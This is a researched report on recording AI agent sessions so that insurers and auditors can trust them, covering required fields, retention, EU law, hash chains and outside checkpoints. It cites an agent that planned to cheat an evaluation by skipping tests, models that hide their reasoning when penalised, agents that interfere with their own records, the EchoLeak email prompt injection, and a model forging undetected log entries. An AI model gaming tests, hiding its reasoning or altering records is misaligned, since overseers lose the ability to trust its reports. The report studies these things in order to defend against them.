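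Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022), new cars and vans sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have a compliant recorder. The data must be machine-readable, and carmakers must protect it against manipulation. A report from the recorder must identify the exact version of the vehicle, including its safety systems. Inspectors must be able to check that the recorder works during a routine roadworthiness test, much as an AIUC-1 auditor checks that an agent's logging is on.

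Both sets of rules protect privacy mainly by collecting little. The UN regulation excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time. Investigators can usually get these from the police or the people involved. An agent log can't leave out as much. A reader needs the times to compare it with an airline's or a bank's records, and the user's request is itself often personal.

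### Which choices carry over to agents

The common format and the reading tool carry over most easily. An auditor who has to write new software for each product's logs won't get through many of them. A duty to make a reading tool available would also expose a weakness in Claude Code's and Codex's files, because their reasoning is encrypted and a tool that can't decrypt it can't read the whole record.

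A fixed list of required items works only in part for agent logs. A car's speed is a number with a known range, but the result of an agent's tool call may be one price or a 40-page contract. A standard can specify which entries a log must contain, but not their length or content in advance. It also can't set a margin of error for a web page. The nearest equivalent is to require the exact text, since a summary of the site's answer in Ana's log could easily omit the refund terms.

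The trigger doesn't work for deciding what an agent should record. A crash can be detected within milliseconds, but if Ana's agent sends a colleague's passport number to the wrong website, the session may look entirely normal and the fraud may follow two months later. A recorder that starts only when there are signs of trouble would have recorded nothing. An agent therefore has to log the whole session from the start.

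Triggers are more useful for deciding how long to keep the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer if an incident needs investigation. It also suggests longer storage where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through the user's accounts or views material about weapons. Under such a scheme, a payment or a deletion would extend storage of the agent's log, much as an airbag deployment preserves a car's crash data. A complaint or a user's grant of access to an outside reader should also extend storage, because otherwise the holder could let the logs expire while the two sides argue about access.

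Overwriting old data is reasonable only if the harm is likely to surface before the data disappears. Aviation regulators have also had to revise this judgement. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) increases the required recording in newly built aircraft from two hours to 25. A 30-day default for agent logs would miss the passport fraud. Developers could choose a better period the way Virginia Tech's researchers did, by collecting incidents, measuring the time between the agent's action and the first complaint, and keeping logs long enough to cover 90% of cases.

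If a contract requires the developer to store nothing, there is no retention period to extend. Ezell and colleagues accept that this makes a full investigation impossible in some cases. They suggest strictly limiting which customers qualify for such contracts, which might at least reduce misuse. These customers could keep their own logs, but the outside reader would then have only the customer's copy.

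The crash tests suggest that the log should also be stored outside the computer the agent controls. An agent with access to a command line can delete files, including its own log. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable. A log stored only on that computer might have been lost too. A tester could let an agent wipe a practice machine and then check whether the log survives elsewhere. This would take little effort and show more about the log's durability than a screenshot of the logging settings.

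### A minimum list of fields

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. They group causes into the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Someone reading Ana's log would want to know which of these explains the false message about the refund. The airline's customer would see the same message whether the booking site left out the refund terms, the software around the model removed them from the site's answer, or the model received them and misreported them.

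The list below combines their recommendations with the fields in *Agentic process evidence*. It also adds a separate copy of what reached the model and a note of any gaps. The note is based on the crash recorder's "complete file" item.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Session identifier, and that of any parent session | To join the work of several agents into one account |
| Number and time of each event | To put events in order and match them with outside records |
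| Product version, model requested and model used | To see whether failures began with an update or a change of model |
| Standing instructions from the developer and deployer | To tell a bad instruction from a bad decision |
| The user's request, word for word | To judge the result against what the user wanted |
| Tools available, their permissions and who granted them | To find access the task didn't need |
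| Each tool call with its arguments | To know what the agent did, whatever it reported |
| Each tool result, as returned and as passed to the model | To check whether the model had the right information |
| Each approval: who gave it, when, and for what action | To check that the person approved what the agent then did |
| Errors, refusals and blocked actions | To find attempts that failed and faults in the tools |
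| The agent's messages to the user | To compare its account with the tool results |
| Identifier of the outcome, such as a booking code | To get from a complaint to the right session |
| How the session ended, and any known gaps | To avoid treating a partial log as a full one |

EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the log needs the full text of what the agent read. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that public accounts don't fully explain how and why the assistant complied. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts the software built from it, the assistant's output and any written reasoning. A log that recorded only "read one email" would be accurate but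 would leave out all of this evidence.

The distinction between what a tool returned and what reached the model also matters in ordinary failures. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around the model passes on only some of the error messages. If an insurance policy covers that software but excludes faults in the model, the insurer would have to pay for the failure. If the log recorded only one copy of the tool result, neither the insurer nor the customer could easily prove where the missing messages were lost.

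*Agentic process evidence* proposes adding a signed statement that names an outcome, such as a code change or a support case, and lists the sessions behind it. Someone who finds faulty code could then retrieve the logs of the sessions that produced it. The statement must also name an accountable owner, although in one example the owner is a support platform's shared email address. The paper's authors work at JFrog, which sells the kind of software registry that would store these records, and they describe the design but do not report it in operation.

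The session format, however, requires too little to serve as a minimum standard for outside readers. Its mandatory fields are a session identifier, the name and version of the software that runs the agent, and at least one event with an identifier, a type and a time. A file could meet the format without containing a prompt, a model name or any tool results. The statement for customer-support cases may also omit the session log if the log contains another company's product secrets. An auditor would then have a signed summary from the company under review, which is close to what consent-based access is supposed to replace.

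A user can fill some gaps in the log that neither the agent's software nor the developer can. Ezell and colleagues note that users may know which accounts they opened to the agent, how their browser was set up and what software was on their machine. A browser agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. A grant of access could include a few questions for the user about such things.

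The minimum should exclude some useful records, such as the developer's change logs and the random settings needed to repeat a run, because users can rarely supply them. The log should not contain passwords or full card numbers; a reference to the card is enough. Written reasoning is worth keeping whenever the product makes it available, since Ezell and colleagues expect it to help with all three groups of causes. A log without it is still usable, but the file should state when the developer has withheld it so that readers don't assume the agent produced none.

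### A sample record

The record below shows one event from a hypothetical version of Ana's booking, in which the software shortened the site's answer before passing it to the model. The standing instructions, the user's request and the list of tools would appear once, at the start of the session.

```json
{
  "session": "booking-0412",
  "parentSession": null,
  "eventNumber": 4,
  "time": "2026-11-03T08:14:22Z",
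  "eventType": "tool_result",
  "product": "travel-assistant 4.1",
  "modelRequested": "model-a",
  "modelUsed": "model-a-2026-10-01",
  "tool": "fare_search",
  "arguments": {
    "from": "LIS", "to": "BER",
    "date": "2026-11-05", "maxPriceEUR": 250
  },
  "resultReturned": "189 EUR non-refundable; 240 EUR refundable",
  "resultPassedToModel": "189 EUR; 240 EUR",
  "error": null,
  "knownGaps": []
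}
```

A reader can see that the site returned the refund terms and that the model never received them. A later event would record the agent's claim that Ana could cancel for free. The developer would have two faults to fix, because the software dropped the refund terms and the model made up a replacement. A log with only the site's original answer would suggest that the model had ignored the terms, while a log with only the shortened version would suggest that the site had left them out.

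The record is small, but a full log of such events would be long. An average session in the data from Zhu and colleagues would produce about a hundred tool results, some thousands of words long. Storing each result twice would nearly double that part of the log, so a developer could reasonably save the second copy only when it differs from the first.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for the logs it controls. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

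Six months would be a large improvement on 30 days, and it would probably cover the passport fraud. But whether the duty applies depends on what the agent does. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves one of the listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks applicants would generally be covered. Ana's booking assistant almost certainly wouldn't be, even though it can spend her money. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the duties don't extend to a coding agent just because a developer used it to write some other product.

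The duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, users who want their logs kept longer have to rely on the product's settings, their contract or their own copy.

Even after those dates, the Act won't specify what an agent's session log must contain. It does set minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database checked, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for agents, so a developer could record the time of every tool call, omit the results and argue that it had complied. A regulator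 could disagree by citing the general purposes in Article 12, which include identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, but an outside reader would prefer not to wait for that dispute to be settled.

### Formats still in development

Standards bodies and software projects are trying to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It covers AI systems in general, so even the finished version may not specify much of what an agent log should record.

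OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to monitor software, has conventions for naming the details of generative AI events, including the model, the number of tokens and the tools it calls. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so the names could change. It also advised against capturing the text of prompts and outputs by default. This suits an engineer looking for slow software and avoids copying private data into monitoring systems, but it leaves an outside reader without the text, as TraceLab's published data did.

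OWASP, a software security non-profit, goes further on approvals. In its AI security standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, it asks for audit logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. Such a log would show whether Ana had approved the €189 fare, but not whether anyone had told her it was non-refundable.

In October 2026, *Agentic process evidence* found no widely adopted standard for tracing an agent's work. Until there is one, an insurer or auditor could publish its own list of required fields and accept any format that contains them, much as insurers set electrical safety requirements before the law did. AIUC could do this by expanding the logging requirement in its standard. But each insurer may ask for something different, and a small developer that has to produce several versions of the same log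 may decide not to produce any.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot had caused an accident. A robot's decisions are easiest to explain when it follows rules written by engineers, because the recorder can save which rule applied. A language model's internal state is a vast set of numbers, and saving them all wouldn't give an auditor a readable explanation.

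Agent logs rely on written reasoning instead, which is sometimes very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. The research they cite also found that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can lead it to hide them and continue the behaviour. Even without that penalty, written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

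The problem is growing as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A law requiring developers to hand over every word of reasoning would therefore give readers less information than it would have a few years ago.

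Crash investigators have a similar difficulty with drivers. A recorder can show that someone pressed the accelerator but not that they meant to press the brake. NHTSA expects the higher sampling rate to help identify such mistakes, because the sequence of pedal movements offers clues about what the driver was trying to do. An agent's actions can offer clues too. If a booking agent misdescribed refund terms in both directions, carelessness would be a plausible explanation. If it did so only when the non-refundable fare paid its maker a commission, a reader would have good reason to suspect something other than carelessness. But a reader would need many sessions to see such a pattern, and Ana's log alone fits either explanation.

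Investigators could also run the agent again. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give them secure access to the same model version and software after serious incidents, which is one reason to record both in the log. Repeating Ana's request a thousand times would show how often the agent invents a refund policy and whether changing its instructions makes this less common, though it might not reveal why the agent did it the first time.

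## Detecting altered and missing records

An insurer that receives Ana's log still has to decide whether to believe it. Even if the log contains every required field, someone may have changed or deleted a record, an action may never have been recorded, or a record may have been false from the start.

| Failure | Example from a booking log | Who might cause it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
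| Record changed afterwards | "Non-refundable" becomes "refundable" in the agent's message | A user seeking a payout | A hash chain, with a recent hash held outside |
| Record deleted | A manager's decision to ignore a warning disappears | A deployer facing a negligence claim | The same |
| Action never recorded | The agent makes two bookings and the log has one | A developer whose software skips entries, or an agent acting outside the recorded path | A record that somebody else keeps |
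| False record written at the time | The log shows an approval that Ana never gave | The developer's software, or the agent | The same |

Whoever holds the log has the best chance to alter it, whether that is the user of a laptop agent or the developer of a hosted one. Agents have also interfered with records, so a reader shouldn't assume that an agent reports its actions accurately. Ordinary software bugs also cause records to go missing, so a gap doesn't always mean that someone tampered with the log.

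Ana's original log has none of these faults. It accurately records a false statement by the agent, which is exactly what a reader needs.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole session. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

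A hash chain links the records in a log by feeding each hash into the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the record at position i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the record before it. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

Suppose instead that the agent warns Ana about the fare. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Record | Stored hash |
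|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a flight | h₁ = 7c1e |
| 2 | The site offers two fares | h₂ = 04b9 |
| 3 | The agent says the €189 fare is non-refundable, and Ana approves it | h₃ = e25a |
| 4 | The agent pays | h₄ = 91d3 |

Ana deletes the third record so she can tell her insurer nobody warned her. The insurer's software finds the payment directly after the site's answer. It combines h₂ with the payment record and gets 5f60, but the file has 91d3. The insurer can tell that something after the second record has changed or gone missing, but not what it was.

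This check catches only a forger who forgets to update the hash. The hash function is public, so Ana could calculate the new value herself and replace 91d3 with 5f60, which would make the shortened chain consistent. A digital signature would stop her if the developer held the signing key, but the developer could still alter the log and sign it again.

Removing the newest records is even easier. If Ana deletes the payment and its hash, the first three records still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file shows that a fourth existed. The insurer would notice only if it, or someone else outside Ana's control, already held h₄.

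In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. Grouping the events into batches and keeping a hash of each batch exposed those at the final event too. But when they wrote an alternative history with its own valid hashes, neither method caught it at any position. They could detect it only by comparing it with hashes already published elsewhere.

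A log therefore needs checkpoints, which are recent hashes kept by an outsider. Ana's software could send h₄ to the insurer as soon as the session ends, before anyone knows whether there will be a claim. The insurer would receive only the 32-byte hash and none of the text. If it later asks for the log, it can check that the file still produces h₄.

Each checkpoint protects only the records that came before it. With hourly checkpoints, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite up to an hour of earlier records and write whatever they like from then on. A company that expects trouble might also delay the next checkpoint, so the insurer should treat a late one as a warning sign.

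Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a blockchain, an approach they recommend when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. They projected that one checkpoint per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Consent-based access seldom needs a blockchain, because the user has already named a reader who can hold the checkpoints.

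If several readers hold checkpoints, they should compare them, because a developer could give the insurer one version of the log and the employer another, each with a valid chain. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, addresses this risk by having independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, which makes it harder to maintain two versions.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

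To check a single record in a hash chain against the latest checkpoint, the reader has to work through every record that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this check shorter.

The software first hashes each record separately. For Ana's four records, call the results a, b, c and d. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the results together to get a single value, the root:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

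To prove that the third record is in the log, Ana supplies the record and two hashes, d and H(a, b). The insurer hashes the record to get c, combines c with d, and combines the result with H(a, b). If the final hash matches the root the insurer received earlier, the record is in the log.

Each time the log doubles, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. A million records is about 20 doublings, so proving that a log of that size contains a particular record takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The software in *Right to History* needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof can show that today's log begins with an unaltered copy of yesterday's.

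Merkle trees suit users who are willing to share a payment record but not the rest of the session. The insurer still has to be careful, because the user chooses what to share and could provide a genuine payment record while leaving out the warning that came just before it.

### What the protection costs

Protecting a log this way takes very little time or storage. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues seems to add about 27 microseconds per event. They report a median addition of about 48, but that seems to be the total recording time, and a plain log took about 20 in the same test. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software prepares a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event.

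These tests consisted of 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one Apple computer. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event when tested on 38 events from five real coding sessions.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive tool calls. It measured a system called Aegis, which keeps records but also intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The 8.3 milliseconds include the round trip to the checking service. One call in 20 took longer than 14.7 milliseconds, and one in 100 took longer than 23.1.

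Even the larger delay is hardly noticeable. It would add less than a second in total to an average coding session of about a hundred tool calls, while a model can take one to 30 seconds to produce a single response, so the delay is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These tests measured how well it stops bad actions, not whether anyone could tamper with its log.

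Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from 0 to 3: none (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3). An insurer could use the scale to compare products, but a log with the top grade can still omit half of what the agent did.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm whose agent sends documents by email. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Its March log is signed and the hash chain is intact, but the log contains three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway delivered four.

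No check of the log alone could have found the fourth email. If the agent had sent only approved emails in March, the log would be exactly the same as if it had also sent an unapproved one without recording it. Any method that reads only the log would give the same result in both cases, so it can't confirm the firm's statement. Depositing hashes outside doesn't help, because they cover only the records that exist.

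The statement is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email that definitely came from the agent and definitely lacked approval disproves it, however many other records are missing, while confirming it requires evidence about every email in the period. The paper therefore allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If the firm has lost the approval server's log for a particular hour, an email from that hour is undecidable because someone may have approved it.

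A reader can test completeness by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

| Agent's action | Outside record | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for a flight | Bank statement or airline booking | What the agent told the user about refunds |
| Sends an email | Mail server's delivery log | Whether the user approved it |
| Changes shared code | Code host's history | Commands that ran only on the user's laptop |
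| Reads a private file | Often none | Anything |

The comparison has to run in both directions. A payment on the bank statement but not in the log suggests a missing record. If a payment is in the log but not on the statement, it may have failed, or the software may have logged it without attempting it.

Users can help here because they can get their own bank statements and booking records without asking the developer. But a user who wants a payout could edit a statement as easily as a transcript, so for a large claim the insurer should get the record directly from the bank.

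Shared accounts weaken the test. In the hypothetical case, either the agent or a person using the same account might have sent the fourth email. The mail server's records can't show which unless they also identify the program that sent the message. A simple precaution is to give the agent its own email account and card number. Whoever runs the agent would then have to account for any unexplained charge on that card.

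Sequence numbers can also reveal gaps. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with many agents, puts independent recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. This works only for the channels that the recorders cover.

### Testing a second record

The best evidence for keeping a second record comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They added a hash chain to a harness, the software that calls tools for a model and writes the log, and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check, but a record kept outside the harness exposed every one as false.

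They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log, but only the framework wrote to it. The other thirteen had no such log.

Some records were missing even though no one had tampered with the logs. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left replies missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but a reader checking what the agent had tried to do would have missed them.

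Without a second record to compare against, careful readers did not reliably detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 logs and asked models and people to spot the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones. A majority vote among three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

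The outside record worked much better. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. In the most rigorous test, the researchers fixed the rules for comparing the two records before running any sessions. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 untouched logs, the only discrepancies it reported were calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

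In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but initially also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs, mostly because the last tool result in a session never goes back to the model. The researchers reduced the false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs, so the test with fixed rules is better evidence.

They then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would not detect. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After a one-line fix made the rule stricter, all 50 new attempts failed, but the stricter rule also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from another product.

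A harness can also falsify the results it passes to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers set one up to change any failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log. In the 11 runs where a test failed, the record of model traffic contained the false pass, but the record of processes exposed it every time by showing that the test had failed. An outside recorder should therefore capture the agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model.

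These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run by researchers who had no reason to falsify the outside record. A company that controls both records could make them agree. As a safeguard, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their record exactly.

If Ana's agent ran on her laptop, an insurer could check whether she had edited her transcript by comparing it with the provider's copy, if the provider had kept one. With a hosted assistant, the same company may run both the harness and the model, in which case its two records wouldn't be independent. The insurer would then have to rely on records from the airline, the booking site and the bank.

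### What hardware attestation vouches for

Software on a user's own computer is also vulnerable to anyone with full administrative control. *Right to History* acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against such a person, who can stop the recorder, change the stored data and rebuild the tree. Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem.

As the computer starts, a security chip measures the software by hashing each component and combining the hashes in protected registers. The chip signs the result with its own key. An outside verifier sends a new random number each time, so that nobody can reuse an old result, and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.

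If the measurements match, the verifier has good evidence that the approved software was running on the machine. It can also confirm the model version, but only if the system measures the model. Matching measurements don't show whether Ana approved the payment or whether the booking site gave accurate information. If the approved software has a bug that drops tool calls, the measurements will still match, so attestation won't reveal the bug.

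In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tied an agent's recorded outcome to such a measurement. In testing, the protocol accepted a valid result, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old result presented as new and a forged outcome. These results show that the protocol can work, but Sokolov used an emulated chip and a made-up measurement in place of a real model's, so they don't show that any real machine is secure.

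Attestation could still help show that a log is complete. If every tool call had to pass through a gateway running attested software, an operator would find it harder to bypass the recorder unnoticed. Readers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier, which may be easier than trusting a company that is facing a claim.

### Drafts for an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts on recording what agents do. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires audit records to be tamper-evident. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing where a confidential document went.

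*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a broader system. In one example, which is close to Ana's case, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell from just one agent's log which of them made the mistake.

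In the proposed system, the user's software records the request and any approvals, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records what happened at its end. A shared identifier connects the records. An independent auditing service signs and registers them in a transparency log, an append-only list that issues a receipt for each entry. Once a record is registered, nobody can plausibly deny that it existed or show a different version to another auditor. The log can hold just a hash of the record, with the text stored elsewhere, but registration still reveals that an interaction took place.

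The independence of the auditing service matters most. The draft also allows each agent to store its own records, but according to the draft, this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. For consent-based access, an insurer or a body chosen by users could run the service, so that the developer wouldn't hold the only copy of the records.

The system can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. It is also far from being a standard. The September 2026 version is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed.

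### The records brokers must keep

American stockbrokers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Rule 17a-4, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out how broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) must preserve their business records. The rule has allowed electronic records since 1997, but at first only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, which the industry calls WORM ("write once, read many").

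The SEC wrote the 1997 rule with optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. It accepted a combination of hardware and software controls in 2003 and software alone in 2019. By then, according to the SEC (2022), some firms were running a separate storage system just to satisfy the rule. The records in their working systems changed with every trade, while the WORM copies could not be changed and were hard to search. SEC staff usually asked for records from the working systems and used the WORM copies only when they suspected that someone had altered the records.

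In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which lets a firm use a system that allows changes if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also let the firm recreate the original record. The requirement covers only final records, so a firm has to preserve its daily list of trades but not each update during the day.

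Trade associations had asked for a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result that inspectors could test. An inspector can ask a firm for the original version of a changed record and see whether the firm can produce it. A similar test could work for agent logs.

The rule also makes someone responsible for giving regulators access to a firm's records. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that each firm once had to hire a third party that could download the records and would promise in writing to supply them to regulators. Since the amendments, a senior executive of the firm can make that promise instead. The executive must be able to retrieve the records, personally or through a specialist on staff, and may name up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists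 to help. This is cheaper than hiring a third party, but a regulator investigating a firm may depend on one of the firm's executives for the records.

Cloud companies that store a broker's records must also file an undertaking. If the broker can access its records without the cloud company's help, the company can file a simpler version, in which it acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises not to obstruct regulators. The company can't use this version if the broker has to ask it to decrypt the records first. Claude Code and Codex users are in a similar position to that broker, because their own files contain encrypted reasoning that they can't decrypt themselves.

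Brokers must by law keep these records and hand them over, and neither they nor their customers can refuse consent. Ana's grant lets an insurer read her log, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the log or to appoint someone to retrieve it. A contract could add both duties. But it shouldn't copy the requirement to recreate every original record, because an agent's log may contain passwords and strangers' details that should be permanently deleted.

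### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Rule 17a-4 leaves each firm's records with the firm, while the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gathers information about orders and trades across American markets in one system. Regulators can use the CAT to follow an order from one firm to another without requesting each firm's records separately, and to compare what different firms reported about that order. This makes it better for checking whether records are missing than any single firm's files.

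The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has also been slow and expensive. The SEC approved it in 2016, and building it has cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. A federal appeals court has struck down the SEC's 2023 order on how to fund it. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2016 estimate of operating costs at $55.8 million and the 2025 budget at more than $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

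In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved further cuts to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and expects them to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The changes include keeping data for less time and dropping functions that regulators seldom use (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). In April the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) asked for comments on the whole system, including who should pay for it. In June *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, urged the SEC to fund the CAT from its own budget and also cited privacy risks and poor governance.

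A central store of agent logs would probably make these problems worse, because an agent's session can contain whole contracts and private conversations, while a trade fits into a few standard fields. It would be much cheaper to leave the logs where they are and collect only a hash of each session. An insurer could store the hashes of a billion sessions in 32 gigabytes and ask for the full log and the matching bank record only when someone makes a claim.

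## Obtaining valid consent

An insurer that holds only the hashes of Ana's sessions needs her permission before it can ask for the text. It is easy to get her to click "I accept", but the click means little if she doesn't know who will read the log or how that could harm her. General Motors (GM) got many drivers to agree this way, and some found out what they had agreed to when their car insurance went up.

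### How General Motors enrolled drivers

GM's cars come with OnStar, a connected service that can call for help after a crash. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case over the data OnStar collected. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint*.

Buyers enrolled at the dealership by going through three screens. The first had OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement to accept, with a warning that anyone who declined would lose "all services", including automatic crash response. The second had a single "accept" button for both maintenance and theft alerts and Smart Driver, a feature that tracked how people drove, so a driver who wanted a warning about low tyre pressure had to join Smart Driver too. The third summarised the driver's choices but left out Smart Driver.

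GM presented its Smart Driver program as a kind of game, with badges and streaks for good driving. Meanwhile it sold records of hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds above 80 miles an hour to Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers. Insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums. Many drivers first learned of the reports when their insurer wrote to them.

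GM also collected precise locations every three seconds, eventually from about nine million cars. It shared this data with Wejo, a data company, and later with Jacobs, a consulting firm, which licensed it to other businesses for purposes such as analysing outdoor advertising and choosing shop locations. GM approved each of these businesses but didn't tell drivers who they were.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against GM, issued on 13 January 2026, lasts 20 years. For the first five, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies, even if the driver agrees. For other uses, GM needs the driver's consent before it collects, uses or shares the data, and each unrelated service needs its own consent. GM may not make a product worse because a driver refuses consent, unless the product technically needs the data.

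GM also had 180 days to delete the data it already held, unless the driver agreed to let GM keep it or an exception applied. It had to treat 30 days of silence as a refusal. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and may not send a company anything new until that company confirms it got the request. GM also has to record which notice each driver saw and when they agreed.

The order allows seven exceptions to consent:

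- giving data to emergency responders
- answering a request the driver makes from the car or app
- responding to a safety message from the car
- complying with legal demands and defending against certain claims
- research and product development, but not marketing
- investigating safety problems, and handling recalls, cyber attacks and warranties
- diagnosing faults

The order imposes no fine. Its research exception is also very broad, because GM has to de-identify data only if it leaves the company. A similar exception in a grant for agent logs would let the reader use Ana's sessions for almost anything except advertising.

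### What a grant should specify

The order's definition of consent is a good starting point for agent logs. The person must take a clear action after seeing a prominent notice that is separate from the privacy policy and terms of service. The notice must state what information the company will collect, the specific purposes, who will receive it and how to withdraw. If it lists only categories of recipients, it must link to a current list of names. Closing a message doesn't count as consent, and neither does a choice made through an interface that undermines the person's judgement.

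A grant of access to agent logs also needs an end date and limits on how the recipient can share them. It should describe the logs narrowly, because "my agent's activity" could include everything in Ana's inbox. The sample grant below is for a hypothetical insurer, Example Mutual, that covers losses caused by her travel assistant.

| Term | Text of the grant |
|---|---|
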